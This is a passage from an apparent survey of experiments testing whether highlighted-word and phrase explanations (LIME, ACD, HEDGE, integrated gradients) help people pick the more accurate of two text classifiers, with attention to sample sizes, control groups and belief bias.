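Both classifiers learned from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 posts to online discussion groups. The posts have headers containing words such as "Posting" and "Host" that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training documents, and 99% of those documents are in the atheism class. A classifier can therefore do well on this collection by using words from the headers. Removing the headers doesn't solve the problem, because the names of prolific posters also indicate the group.

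Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes, on the original posts. They then deleted by hand many of the words that would not help classify other documents, and trained a second support vector machine on the remaining text. To test how the two would perform in the real world, they collected 819 web pages about each subject.

| | Test accuracy (newsgroup posts) | Accuracy on the web pages |
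|---|---|---|
| **Original classifier** | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| **Cleaned classifier** | 88.6% | 69.0% |

On the web pages, the original classifier did little better than a coin toss. Anyone who went by test accuracy would have picked it.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They had basic knowledge of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker looked at six documents, with up to six highlighted words per explanation, before choosing a classifier. The researchers randomised the position of the classifiers and the order of the documents.

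The experiment had four conditions, with 100 workers in each. Two used LIME to find the words. The other two used a simpler "greedy" method, which deletes the word that contributes most to the predicted class, then the next, until the prediction changes. It then shows the deleted words. For each method, one condition used random documents and the other used submodular pick, which favours documents whose explanations cover the classifier's important words.

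Ribeiro and colleagues found that 89% of workers chose the cleaned classifier when they saw LIME explanations of documents selected by submodular pick. The margin of error for 100 workers is about six points, so this is far above chance. With either kind of explanation, workers did much better when documents were selected by submodular pick than at random. They also did better with LIME than with the greedy method under both ways of selecting documents. The researchers judged that workers did well in all four conditions.

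It makes sense that submodular pick helps, because a classifier's highlighted words can look sensible for one document and not for another. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) gives an example from the same collection of posts. A simple classifier separated posts about electronics from posts about encryption with 92% test accuracy. For one post, LIME picked out "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". The paper calls these words relevant and says they made the model seem very credible. For another post, the words LIME picked out were uninformative.

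Two of the three words in the credible list also seem to be spurious, in the same way as "Posting". Sternlight is a surname and Netcom was an internet provider, so these words presumably identify who wrote the post and how they got online. A person who doesn't recognise the names could easily take them for technical terms.

### The missing group without explanations

Every worker in the 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues saw explanations, so the results can show that one kind of explanation works better than another, but not how much any of them helps compared with seeing the documents alone. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) make this criticism in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, and add that Ribeiro and colleagues did not test their results for statistical significance.

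As a rough estimate, a group without explanations would probably have scored a little below 50%. The original classifier is 5.4 percentage points more accurate than the cleaned one on newsgroup posts, so workers who saw only the posts and predictions, and who counted right answers, would have tended to choose the wrong classifier. With just six posts, many would have seen no difference and guessed at random.

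Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a study by Groce and others, whose participants looked at many mistakes on the newsgroup data without noticing its serious problems. So most of the difference between 50% and 89% probably comes from the explanations. Measuring their effect would still have been better, especially as 100 more workers would have cost very little.

Alqaraawi and colleagues did include a group that saw no explanations in their own experiment, which used images and had 64 participants. Participants had to predict whether a neural network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new picture, after seeing 12 similar pictures and the network's results on them. Those who also saw which parts of the 12 pictures had influenced the network were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045). Predicting a network's output is a different task from choosing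 between two models, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but this one shows that the benefit of an explanation can be modest when there is a proper comparison.

A more serious limitation of the 2016 experiment is how Ribeiro and colleagues made the better classifier. They deleted words that looked irrelevant to them, then asked other people to find the classifier that relied on irrelevant-looking words. The deletions did improve accuracy on the web pages, so the workers were right to prefer the cleaned classifier. But a classifier can also be worse because it had too little training or combines sensible words badly, and then a layperson may not see any words that look irrelevant.

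### A simulated user who never mistakes a word

Ribeiro and colleagues also had a simulated user choose between two classifiers, using the product reviews and artificial features described earlier. Each classifier was a random forest of 30 decision trees. The two in each pair had nearly the same validation accuracy but clearly different accuracy on the final test data.

The simulated user looked at the explanations for a few reviews and marked every artificial feature in them. It then counted the predictions across the whole validation set that depended on the marked features, and treated these as untrustworthy. With LIME, a prediction was untrustworthy if removing the marked features changed the output of LIME's linear model. The user chose the classifier with fewer untrustworthy predictions.

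Across 800 runs, LIME beat the greedy method no matter how the simulation chose the reviews, and LIME with submodular pick did best. A third method, which uses gradients to explain a smoothed approximation of the classifier, was only slightly better than guessing.

These results depend on two generous assumptions about the user. First, the simulated user recognises every spurious feature it sees and never suspects a useful word, whereas a real user has to work out whether "netcom" is a technical term. Second, the simulated user applies what it has learned to the whole validation set, about 320 reviews by the paper's figures, which a Mechanical Turk worker who has seen six documents can't do. The simulation is good evidence that a handful of LIME explanations contain enough information to choose correctly, but it can't show whether people would manage to use it.

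The comparison with the greedy method isn't quite fair, either. Greedy explanations have no scores, so the simulated user rejected any prediction whose explanation contained a marked feature, even if the feature had hardly affected it. Some of LIME's lead may come from this cruder rule.

### Asking workers to delete the bad words

People recognised spurious words better than one might expect, at least in the newsgroup data. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers ten documents, each with ten highlighted words from the original classifier, and asked them to mark words for deletion. The workers did not know that the web pages existed.

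Ten workers did the first round, which gave ten retrained classifiers. Five new workers then deleted words from each of these, and five more did the same for each of the results, which gave 250 final classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose as the workers deleted words, and rose further when submodular pick chose the documents. With submodular pick, workers deleted about 200 words over the three rounds that led to each final classifier. At least half of the workers chose 174 of these words, and all of them chose 68.

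This is more direct evidence than the choice task because it tests whether the words people object to harm the classifier. If the workers had been deleting useful words, accuracy would have fallen. But they only worked on a classifier known to have many bad words. A pathologist comparing two products also has to recognize when one is sound, so the experiment would have been more informative if some workers had cleaned a sound classifier. People who expect to find faults may delete words that a classifier needs.

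### Huskies and wolves

The best-known experiment in the LIME paper used images and a single classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever the bottom of the picture showed snow or a light background, whatever the animal looked like.

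They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. The model misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe all ten predictions as incorrect, which would have made the model much easier to distrust. The students said whether they trusted the model to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again.

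| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students clearly learned about the snow. McNemar's test counts only the students who changed their answers, and by that test the increase from 12 to 25 is significant whatever the individual changes were. The fall in trust is less certain, because the published totals fit more than one pattern of changes. The exact p-value is 0.016 if seven students stopped trusting the model and none started, but 0.09 if ten stopped and three started.

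The study also had no control group. All the students answered the same questions about the same pictures twice, and being asked again might have made some of them more suspicious even without an explanation.

The design has another weakness that a larger sample would not fix. The experiment included only a bad model, so a student who distrusts every model would get a perfect score. The researchers would have needed to include a good model to find out whether the explanations made students more discerning or just more wary. The two-model choice task avoids this problem because users cannot reject one classifier without accepting the other.

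### When both classifiers give the same answer

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, ran a stricter version of the choice task. They used only documents that both classifiers put in the same class, so the predictions gave participants no clue about which classifier was better. They also included two conditions with random highlighting. Random highlighting is not quite the same as no explanation, but it serves much the same purpose, because any success participants have with it doesn't depend on knowing which words the classifier used.

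The classifiers were convolutional networks, which scan a text with filters that respond to particular runs of two, three or four words. One pair sorted Amazon product reviews into positive and negative. The better network trained until it stopped improving, after eight passes through the data, and the worse one trained for a single pass. Their F1 scores were 0.90 and 0.81.

The other pair classified abstracts of scientific papers as computer science, mathematics or physics. The better network was trained on abstracts from all parts of each subject. The worse one was trained on the same number, but from only one specialty per subject: computational linguistics, dynamical systems and quantum physics. Their F1 scores were 0.94 and 0.85.

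Participants saw one document at a time, with up to three highlighted fragments for each network, and said which network was more reasonable and whether they were confident. Right answers scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if unsure, wrong answers scored −1 or −0.5, and no preference scored 0. An uninformative explanation method should therefore average about zero.

Besides LIME and random highlighting, the study tested four methods:

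- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the network's output score backwards through its layers and divides it among the words.
- DeepLIFT does the same with the difference between the output for the document and the output for a blank one.
- Grad-CAM-Text, which was new, scores a phrase by how strongly the filters respond to it and how much the prediction depends on those filters.
- The decision-tree method, also new, trains trees to imitate the last part of the network and shows the phrases that the trees used.

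LRP and DeepLIFT each came in two versions, one that highlights words and one that highlights phrases of two to four words. There were 100 documents of each type. Both networks had classified half of them correctly and the other half incorrectly. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair of explanations for a review, while one graduate or postgraduate student in a technical subject judged each pair for an abstract. The average scores were as follows:

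| | Reviews, both right | Reviews, both wrong | Abstracts, both right | Abstracts, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| LIME | 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| LRP, words | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.04 | −0.09 | **0.24** | −0.01 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
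| Grad-CAM-Text | **0.11** | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Decision trees | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.22 | −0.03 |

On the reviews, no explanation method helped workers pick the better classifier. Grad-CAM-Text had the highest overall score, 0.07, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no significant difference between it and the other methods, including random highlighting. If every worker had answered confidently, a score of 0.07 would mean that about 53% of answers were right. The three workers who judged the same explanations also hardly agreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa was about 0.05, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

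LRP and DeepLIFT with phrases did better on the abstracts, but only when both networks were right. Their best score, 0.24, corresponds to 62% right answers if everyone was confident. This result is uncertain because each figure for the abstracts rests on 50 answers, so its standard error could be as high as 0.14, and because 0.24 is the highest of nine scores. When both networks were wrong, no method stood out. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that even a good network has no convincing evidence for a wrong prediction.

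The decision trees' −0.22 suggests that participants sometimes relied on features of the explanations that are poor guides to a network's accuracy. People tended to prefer the explanation with more highlighted text when two explanations were otherwise about equally sensible. But the tree for the better network often relied on a few highly relevant phrases, so it highlighted less. Some participants also said they marked a network down for oddly cut fragments, such as one that ran from the end of one sentence into the beginning of the next.

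Despite these near-zero scores, LIME did best in the study's second task, in which participants saw only the highlighted fragments from a confident prediction by the better network and guessed the class. LIME scored 0.69 on reviews and 0.70 on abstracts, on the same scale from −1 to 1. When the network was wrong, LIME still scored 0.64 on both, which means that people usually guessed the wrong class from its words. A method can therefore be very good at finding words that fit a prediction without helping users judge the classifier that made it. If both networks classify a review as positive, LIME will probably find positive words for both.

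In a third task, participants had to guess the true class of a text without seeing it. They saw the network's uncertain prediction, its probability, and the evidence for and against it. When the prediction was wrong, every method scored between −0.25 and −0.55. Participants mostly chose the network's wrong class, even though they were shown the evidence against it.

### Why LIME worked in one experiment and not in the other

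If all the workers in the 2016 experiment had been confident, their 89% would equal a score of 0.78 on Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's scale. LIME scored −0.02 on the reviews and 0.03 on the abstracts. The gap in performance between classifiers can't explain much of this difference, because it was 11.7 points of accuracy for the religion classifiers and nine points of F1 for each pair of networks.

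The number of documents explains some of the difference. The 2016 workers gave one answer after seeing six documents, while the 2019 participants gave an answer for each document. A user could judge six documents separately, go with the majority and toss a coin on ties. If they were right on 62% of documents, the best rate for the abstracts, they would choose the better network about 72% of the time. But with LIME, the rate on the abstracts was only about 52% per document, which would rise to 53% over six documents. To reach 89% this way, a user would need to be right on about 75% of documents.

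The 2016 experiment also used submodular pick to find revealing documents, whereas the 2019 study did not choose documents based on their explanations. The 2016 workers were asked which classifier would do best in the real world, so they had reason to look for words that would not help elsewhere. The 2019 study's wording, "more reasonable", is vaguer, and someone could fairly answer by choosing the explanation that reads better.

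The most important difference is probably the kind of fault. People can see that "Posting" is a bad reason to call a document atheist without knowing anything about machine learning. The worse review network had no such obvious fault. It had learned too little, so it might have given slightly too much weight to one ordinary word and too little to another. The worse abstract network may well have treated "quantum" as a sign of physics, which is reasonable, but highlighting doesn't show the other physics words it never learned.

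The hospital's two classifiers could have either kind of fault. If B relies on the name of the oncology clinic, six well-chosen reports with highlighted words may be enough to reveal it. But if B is worse because it was trained on fewer reports, its highlighted words may look as sensible as A's. The hospital doesn't know in advance which kind of fault to expect, so sensible-looking explanations from both classifiers are weak evidence that they are equally accurate.

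The type of text also matters. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that keywords are probably enough to classify the abstracts, while many reviews contain both praise and complaints that a classifier has to weigh against each other. The decision trees give some idea of how much more complicated this is. Each tree needed more than 5,500 nodes to imitate the better review network about 85% of the time, while the trees for the better abstract network needed between 325 and 565 and imitated it slightly more closely. Three highlighted fragments can show only a small part of how the review network reached its answer.

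Both experiments used older models. The support vector machines treated a post as a collection of separate words, and the convolutional networks processed at most four words at a time before combining the results. In a transformer, any word can change the effect of any other, so a few highlighted words leave out more of what the model did. A header word like "Posting" might still stand out in a transformer's explanation, but the 89% may not carry over to faults that depend on how words combine.

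## Does showing word combinations make the choice easier?

Highlighting single words can't show how a classifier treats a phrase like "no evidence of carcinoma", so adding phrases to an explanation should make some faults easier to see. Singh and colleagues tested this in the paper that introduced ACD, the method that builds a tree of phrases from scored words. Their experiment appears to be the only one in which people used phrase explanations to choose between two text classifiers.

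### Eleven students and a damaged network

The participants were eleven graduate students at the researchers' own university who had all taken a machine learning class, which makes them closer to developers than to end users. Of the three tasks they worked on, only one involved text, which was labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other two were recognising handwritten digits and naming the objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

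For each task, the researchers made a worse copy of a trained network by randomly shuffling some of its weights, the numbers a network learns during training.

| | Weights permuted | Test accuracy of the original | Test accuracy of the damaged copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Film-review sentences** | 25% | 85.8% | 79.8% |
| **Handwritten digits** | 25% | 97.7% | 79.6% |
| **ImageNet photographs** | 0.8% | 42.8% | 32.3% |

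For each question, students saw two examples, each with an explanation from both networks, and chose which network had the higher predictive accuracy. The researchers picked examples on which the networks disagreed most. Each pair had one example that only the original network got right and one that only the damaged copy got right. Counting correct answers would therefore give a tie, so any success had to come from the explanations.

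The students saw explanations from ACD, contextual decomposition, integrated gradients and occlusion. Contextual decomposition supplies ACD's scores, and here it was presumably shown without the tree of phrases. Occlusion blanks out part of the input and measures how far the prediction score falls. Each student answered three questions for each method on each task, 36 in all. The three questions on a task used the same examples for every method.

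### The result on film reviews

Students picked the original network more often than chance with ACD and contextual decomposition, but not with integrated gradients or occlusion. ACD had the highest score, and its lead was statistically significant over integrated gradients and occlusion but not over contextual decomposition. The researchers published the scores in a chart, without giving the percentages in the text.

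The comparison with contextual decomposition is the best test of whether word combinations help, because ACD uses the same scoring method and adds the tree. Integrated gradients and occlusion also score the individual words differently, so ACD's lead over them could come from better word scores. The experiment is some evidence that people can spot a damaged network from this kind of score, but it doesn't show that the phrases helped. Singh and colleagues seem to agree, since they write that "the hierarchy only provided benefits in the more complicated ImageNet setting".

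### The results on digits and photographs

ACD did about as well as the other methods on the digits. On the photographs, students beat chance only with ACD, but its lead over the other methods was not statistically significant, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.15. If those come from the same one-sided test that the researchers used for the film reviews, the usual two-sided values would be between 0.14 and 0.30.

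Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) describe the same experiment in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*. They repeat that only ACD beat chance on ImageNet and say that it substantially outperformed the other methods, but they omit the p-values. For the film reviews, they report the same result as the original paper. Students beat chance with both ACD and contextual decomposition, and the two methods did not differ significantly.

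In their review, Singh, Ha and Yu write that the researchers damaged the networks "while keeping the same predicted label". This can't be true of the film-review sentences in the survey. Exactly one of the two networks classified each sentence correctly, so their labels must have differed.

### How much eleven students can show

Eleven students answering three questions each gives 33 answers per method on each task. If the answers were independent, a group that guessed would score between about 33% and 67% in 95% of such experiments. To beat chance at the usual two-sided 5% threshold, the students would need 23 right answers out of 33, or 70%. With 22 right answers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 80%. A method that just beats chance here could therefore be very useful or barely better than guessing.

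Differences between methods are even harder to detect, because one method would have to lead another by about 20 percentage points to reach significance on a one-sided test. If phrases raised the share of right answers from 65% to 75%, an experiment of this size would detect the improvement only about one time in five. Detecting it 80% of the time would have required about 256 answers per method, or about 85 students. The lack of a significant difference between ACD and contextual decomposition is therefore weak evidence that phrases don't help.

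The true uncertainty is probably larger, because all eleven students judged the same three pairs of sentences. Reusing the examples makes the comparison between methods fairer, but three pairs then have to represent all film reviews. If the damaged network happened to look clearly worse on one pair, most of the students would get that question right. Even a correlation of 0.2 between students' answers to the same question would make the 33 answers only as informative as 11 independent ones, and the margin of error around 50% would grow from 17 points to about 30.

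Each student also saw the same sentences four times, once with each method. A student who had already decided which network was better might have kept that opinion when the sentences came up again. The researchers randomised the order of the questions, so this shouldn't have favoured any one method, but it could have made the methods look more alike than they are.

### Is a damaged network a fair test?

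A hospital choosing between two classifiers will normally be comparing properly trained products, one of which is worse because it learned from fewer reports, learned from the wrong reports or relies on a spurious feature. It will rarely have to choose between a classifier and a scrambled copy of it.

Scrambling a classifier's weights may make its explanations odd in ways that these ordinary faults would not. A damaged pathology classifier might give a high score to "the" or "specimen", or treat "no evidence of carcinoma" as stronger evidence of cancer than "carcinoma" alone. Anyone could see that something was wrong with that classifier, whereas the explanations of one trained on too few reports might look normal.

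The results of the earlier experiments fit this worry. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's participants could not tell apart two review networks whose F1 scores differed by nine points because the worse one was undertrained. The Berkeley students beat chance with an accuracy gap of only six points. If the size of the gap mattered most, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's participants should have done better than the students. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in other ways, such as the participants' training and the number of examples per question.

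Researchers could check this by showing people the coloured trees with the words hidden. If people still picked the original network, they would be responding to how orderly the display looked rather than judging whether the network had good reasons for its predictions. A better experiment would use two properly trained networks and show one group the word scores and another group the same scores with phrases added.

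Disorder also doesn't always mean that a network is less accurate. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM on ordinary film-review sentences and also on isolated words with the wrong labels. It was as accurate on sentences as a normally trained network. They scored its words by running the network on each word alone. The scores correlated at −0.38 with a reference measure of each word's sentiment, compared with 0.68 for the normal network. A user who saw those scores would probably reject a network that was just as accurate. HEDGE, the method that splits a text from the top, scores its phrases in much the same way. Jin and colleagues' own methods, which average over different surrounding words, still gave sensible scores for the altered network.

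### Why phrases might still help

Singh and colleagues had reason to expect phrases to help. They cite work in psychology and philosophy suggesting that people prefer explanations that are simple but informative, with the right amount of detail. They designed ACD's small tree to strike that balance by including interactions without showing every phrase.

Phrase-level explanations can also reveal differences between properly trained networks. Chen and colleagues used HEDGE to compare two networks on a positive film review containing the phrase "not a bad". BERT treated the phrase as a unit and labelled the review correctly. An LSTM missed the interaction between "not" and "bad" and mislabelled the review because of the word "bad". BERT was also more accurate overall on that dataset, at 92.4% against 84.2%, so a user who preferred it for its handling of negation would have chosen the more accurate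 network.

The researchers picked this single example, and the predictions alone show which network is right about the review. Nobody seems to have tested whether phrases help people choose between classifiers in the harder case, where both are right for now, as with "no evidence of carcinoma".

Users who compare classifiers by phrases also need reliable scores, but different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Chen and colleagues applied HEDGE and ACD to an LSTM that wrongly labelled a negative review as positive. HEDGE scored "bravura" as positive and "emptiness" as negative, and showed "bravura exercise" turning "in emptiness" positive, which explains the mistake. ACD scored "bravura" as negative and "emptiness" as positive, and did not show the interaction. A user who saw only ACD's tree would have understood the network's mistake differently.

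Jin and colleagues found a more general problem with ACD's scores when they compared each method's phrase scores with people's sentiment ratings of the same phrases. For an LSTM with 82% accuracy, the correlation was 0.19 with ACD, 0.47 with contextual decomposition and 0.57 with the best method they tested. Low agreement with people could mean that the network itself treats phrases strangely, but all the methods explained the same network, so at least some of the disagreement must come from the methods. This makes it harder to believe that ACD's phrases helped the students recognise the better network.

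### Which explanation do people trust?

Singh and colleagues also asked the eleven students to rank the four kinds of explanation by how much each made them trust the model. Each student ranked explanations for three examples per task. On the film reviews and the photographs, ACD ranked significantly higher than every other method (p < 0.005). On the digits, it ranked significantly higher than occlusion only. Its average rank on the photographs was 3.5, where 4 is the best.

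On the film reviews, the students clearly trusted ACD more than contextual decomposition, although it did not make them significantly better at picking the more accurate network. We can't tell from the rankings whether the extra trust was deserved, because all the explanations were for correct predictions by the undamaged network. ACD might have made the damaged network look more trustworthy too.

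Jin and colleagues used the same kind of ranking to compare their own methods with earlier ones. One of their methods, sampling and occlusion, replaces the words around a phrase with others drawn from a language model, measures how much removing the phrase changes the output, and averages the results. On film reviews classified by BERT, people ranked this method significantly above ACD (p < 0.05) and above GradSHAP, which adds up word scores (p < 0.001).

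All four displays in that comparison showed phrases arranged in a tree, so the rankings mostly compare ways of scoring phrases. The comparison with GradSHAP comes closest to testing interactions, because a method that adds up word scores can't show "not" reversing "interesting". A separate test used an LSTM that identified the relation between two people or organisations in a sentence. Participants ranked another of the researchers' methods, sampling and contextual decomposition, far above ordinary contextual decomposition (p < 10⁻⁶). People seem to like explanations in which phrases make sense, but neither test had them choose between a better and a worse classifier.

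In *Can I trust you more?*, Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) also left out wrong predictions, the cases that matter most for choosing between two classifiers. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to choose between LIME's explanation of a prediction and one that showed interactions. Workers saw only sentences that the network had classified correctly and where an interaction had the opposite sign to LIME's scores for the same words. The researchers excluded wrong predictions to avoid confusing explanations "arising from a misbehaving model".

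### Guessing the prediction from a phrase

Chen and colleagues tested whether people could guess a network's prediction from its most important word or phrase. Nine Mechanical Turk workers judged explanations for 100 film reviews and could answer "positive", "negative" or, if they couldn't tell, "N/A". For an LSTM, the guesses matched the network's predictions 89% of the time with HEDGE explanations, 85% with LIME and 68% with ACD.

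One phrase method beat LIME by four points, but with 100 reviews, that difference could easily be chance. The other, ACD, did much worse, which suggests that including phrases doesn't by itself make an explanation clearer.

The researchers then used HEDGE to explain three networks of different accuracy:

| | Accuracy | Guesses that matched the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **LSTM** | 87% | 89% |
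| **Convolutional network** | 90% | 84% |
| **BERT** | 97% | 75% |

The more accurate the network, the worse workers were at guessing its predictions. Workers who took a clear explanation as a sign of accuracy would have preferred the LSTM, the least accurate of the three networks. The study didn't ask them to choose a network, so we don't know whether they would have made this mistake.

The pattern probably arises because BERT relies more on context. Chen and colleagues scattered the words of each network's most important phrase at random through the rest of the text. On short film reviews, this lowered BERT's probability for its predicted class by 0.124 on average, and the LSTM's by 0.020. The researchers also cut explanations to at most five words, which may have removed more of what mattered to BERT.

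### Agreement with a human annotator

Phrase scores can also agree better with a person's judgement than word scores do. Buckmann and Hill (2024), in *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*, tested this on 30 sentences of financial news, half positive and half negative. Their classifier feeds a sentence to a small language model and applies logistic regression to the numbers the model produces. To score a word, they deleted it and measured how far the sentence moved from the boundary between the classes. To score phrases, they deleted whole grammatical units instead.

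Buckmann and Hill both marked which parts of the sentences they considered positive or negative. The rank correlation between the classifier's scores and the first author's marks was 0.31 for words and 0.66 for phrases. The improvement is large, but it comes from one annotator who had helped build the classifier. Buckmann and Hill say little about the result because they found phrases difficult to mark. Some of the shortened sentences made no sense, and others were no longer about the original topic.

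Part of the improvement may also come from less noisy scores rather than from interactions. Deleting a single word often leaves an ungrammatical sentence, and the bad grammar affects the classifier's output, which adds noise to the scores. Deleting a whole unit avoids much of this noise.

Agreement with a person would help someone choose between classifiers only if it were lower for the less accurate classifier. Buckmann and Hill did not test this, but they found that phrase scores varied about 30% more than word scores between classifiers trained on different samples of the same size. Someone comparing two classifiers by their phrases would therefore see more differences that may be unrelated to accuracy.

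### The effort of reading phrases

Phrases take longer to read than highlighted words, but the experiments required little reading. Singh and colleagues used film-review sentences of 5 to 20 words so that the trees would be easy to display. A tree for a whole pathology report would not fit on a screen. Kang and colleagues, whose SPEX method finds word combinations in long texts, acknowledge that reviewing the combinations by hand can be slow and that they need better ways to display them.

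The 2025 study of CafGa, the tool that lets users group words themselves, suggests that beginners find it harder to use and learn. Boyle and colleagues asked six people with machine-learning experience and four without it to build explanations. On a scale from 1 to 7, the experienced users rated the tool 5.0 for ease of use and 5.2 for ease of learning, while the beginners rated it 3.0 and 3.5. The beginners still rated it 6.3 for helping them understand the language model, slightly above the experienced users' 5.8.

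Only four other people, all of whom worked with AI, compared these human-made explanations with two automatic ones. They picked the human-made explanation as the most helpful 64% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Both automatic methods also grouped words, so the result favours groups chosen by people over groups chosen by a program, but it doesn't show that groups are better than single words. The participants also saw only one model at a time.

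Users who choose the groups themselves may also rearrange the words until the explanation confirms what they already believe. CafGa is meant to prevent this with a chart of how quickly the model's answer changes as the user removes the most important groups, but a pathologist would have to learn to read that chart too.

Clinical users may find detailed explanations tiring for similar reasons. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) examined how different levels of explanation affect mental demand and stress in breast cancer care. According to the paper, overly complex explanations can make a task more mentally demanding, and concise, visually clear explanations limited to relevant information are preferable. The study did not test phrases, but a tree with several rows for every sentence would be hard to keep concise.

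*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations based on pairs of phrases did better than other types on agreement with human annotations, on complexity, and on how well they allow someone to predict the model's output. The researchers conclude that such explanations may be easier for people to understand, but they measured these qualities automatically, without asking anyone to use the explanations. They also evaluated faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, but do not list it among the advantages of phrase pairs.

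## When do explanations make the worse classifier look better?

People who compare two classifiers by their highlighted words usually infer that the one relying on more sensible words is more accurate. This inference can fail if the explanation is unfaithful, meaning that the highlighted words aren't the ones the classifier relies on. It can also fail when the explanation is faithful, because the words that look sensible may not be the ones that best predict the class.

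Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. It is the only one of these qualities a user can see on the screen. Suppose classifier B highlights "malignant melanoma" in a report and classifier A highlights "margins". Most people would prefer B's explanation, even if "margins" were the better predictor of a tumour. It would be if doctors often wrote "rule out malignant melanoma" when they sent in harmless moles, and the hospital's pathologists mostly discussed margins when they had found a tumour.

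### An automatic test for sensible words

*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2025) presents TOKI, a program that automates the same inference. Given a correct prediction, TOKI uses an explanation method to find the words that contributed most, and labels the prediction trustworthy if their meanings relate to the name of the class. The researchers compared these labels with human judgements of about 8,000 predictions. TOKI's accuracy was 142% higher than that of a rule based only on the classifier's confidence.

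One of their examples shows why people find this inference attractive. A classifier built on BERT correctly labelled an Amazon review as negative, with high confidence. According to LIME, the most important words included "back", "the", "anything" and "through". When the researchers deleted some of these words, the classifier changed its answer to positive, although the review still contained "too slow" and "give up". Adding "back", "through" and "anything" to a positive review made the classifier label it negative. These edits are good evidence that the explanation was faithful, because they show that the classifier's output depended on the odd words.

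However, TOKI's score measures agreement with people, so a classifier with more "trustworthy" predictions isn't necessarily more accurate on new documents. If people are wrong about which words predict a class, a classifier that agrees with them will be wrong too.

### Explanations that don't match the classifier

An unfaithful explanation can leave users worse off than no explanation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a new version of the husky and wolf experiment that adds the control groups missing from the original. Participants saw a biased model's predictions on five pictures, then predicted its output on seven new ones. Those who were shown explanations containing no information about the model did worse than those who were shown no explanations.

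Even a faithful explanation may not help anyone choose a classifier, because explanations do not always contain information useful for that choice, as *Conversational Explanations* (2025) notes. The paper tested whether non-experts understood explanations by asking them to choose the most accurate of three image classifiers. The images were selected so that only someone who understood the explanations could choose correctly. A hospital can't select its examples this way, because it would already need to know which classifier was most accurate.

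### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. For example, "All birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" is logically valid, and so is the same argument about cats. People reject the bird argument more often because they know that birds fly.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) argue in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that the same tendency distorts experiments on explanations. If a model usually gives the answer a person would give, participants can predict its output from their own knowledge and ignore the explanation. They can also easily pick the better of two models if one obviously departs from common sense. The researchers suggest that this happened in the newsgroup experiment.

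The experiments used three models that answer questions by selecting text from a Wikipedia passage. The task is reading comprehension, so the results may not carry over exactly to classifiers.

- The good model was BERT, trained on a standard set of questions.
- The medium model was a smaller version of BERT trained on the same questions. Its F1 score was about 20 points lower.
- The bad model was BERT trained to follow a silly rule. It looked for the last word of the question and selected the first place where that word appeared in the passage.

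The researchers compared integrated gradients with plain gradients as ways of choosing ten words to highlight. Plain gradients measure only how sensitive the output is to each word of the actual text, without the gradual path from a blank baseline that integrated gradients use.

In the first experiment, 123 Mechanical Turk workers tried to predict a model's answers. They saw the model's real answer after each attempt, so they could learn. The table shows how often they were right after 15 practice questions.

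| | No explanation | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good model** | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| **Bad model** | 16% | 69% | 58% |

Without explanations, workers never learned the bad model's rule. They gave the true answer to the question 48% of the time, three times as often as they gave the model's answer. Both kinds of explanation helped a lot. Integrated gradients did better than the other method on the good model but worse on the bad one, so a researcher who tested only the good model would have concluded that integrated gradients was the better method.

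### Choosing between a good model and a mediocre one

In the second experiment, 48 workers saw highlighted words from two models side by side and chose the model they thought would perform better "in the wild". Each worker answered 30 questions. The table shows how often they chose the better model.

| | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| **Good against bad** | 89% | 95% |
| **Good against medium** | 85% | 52% |

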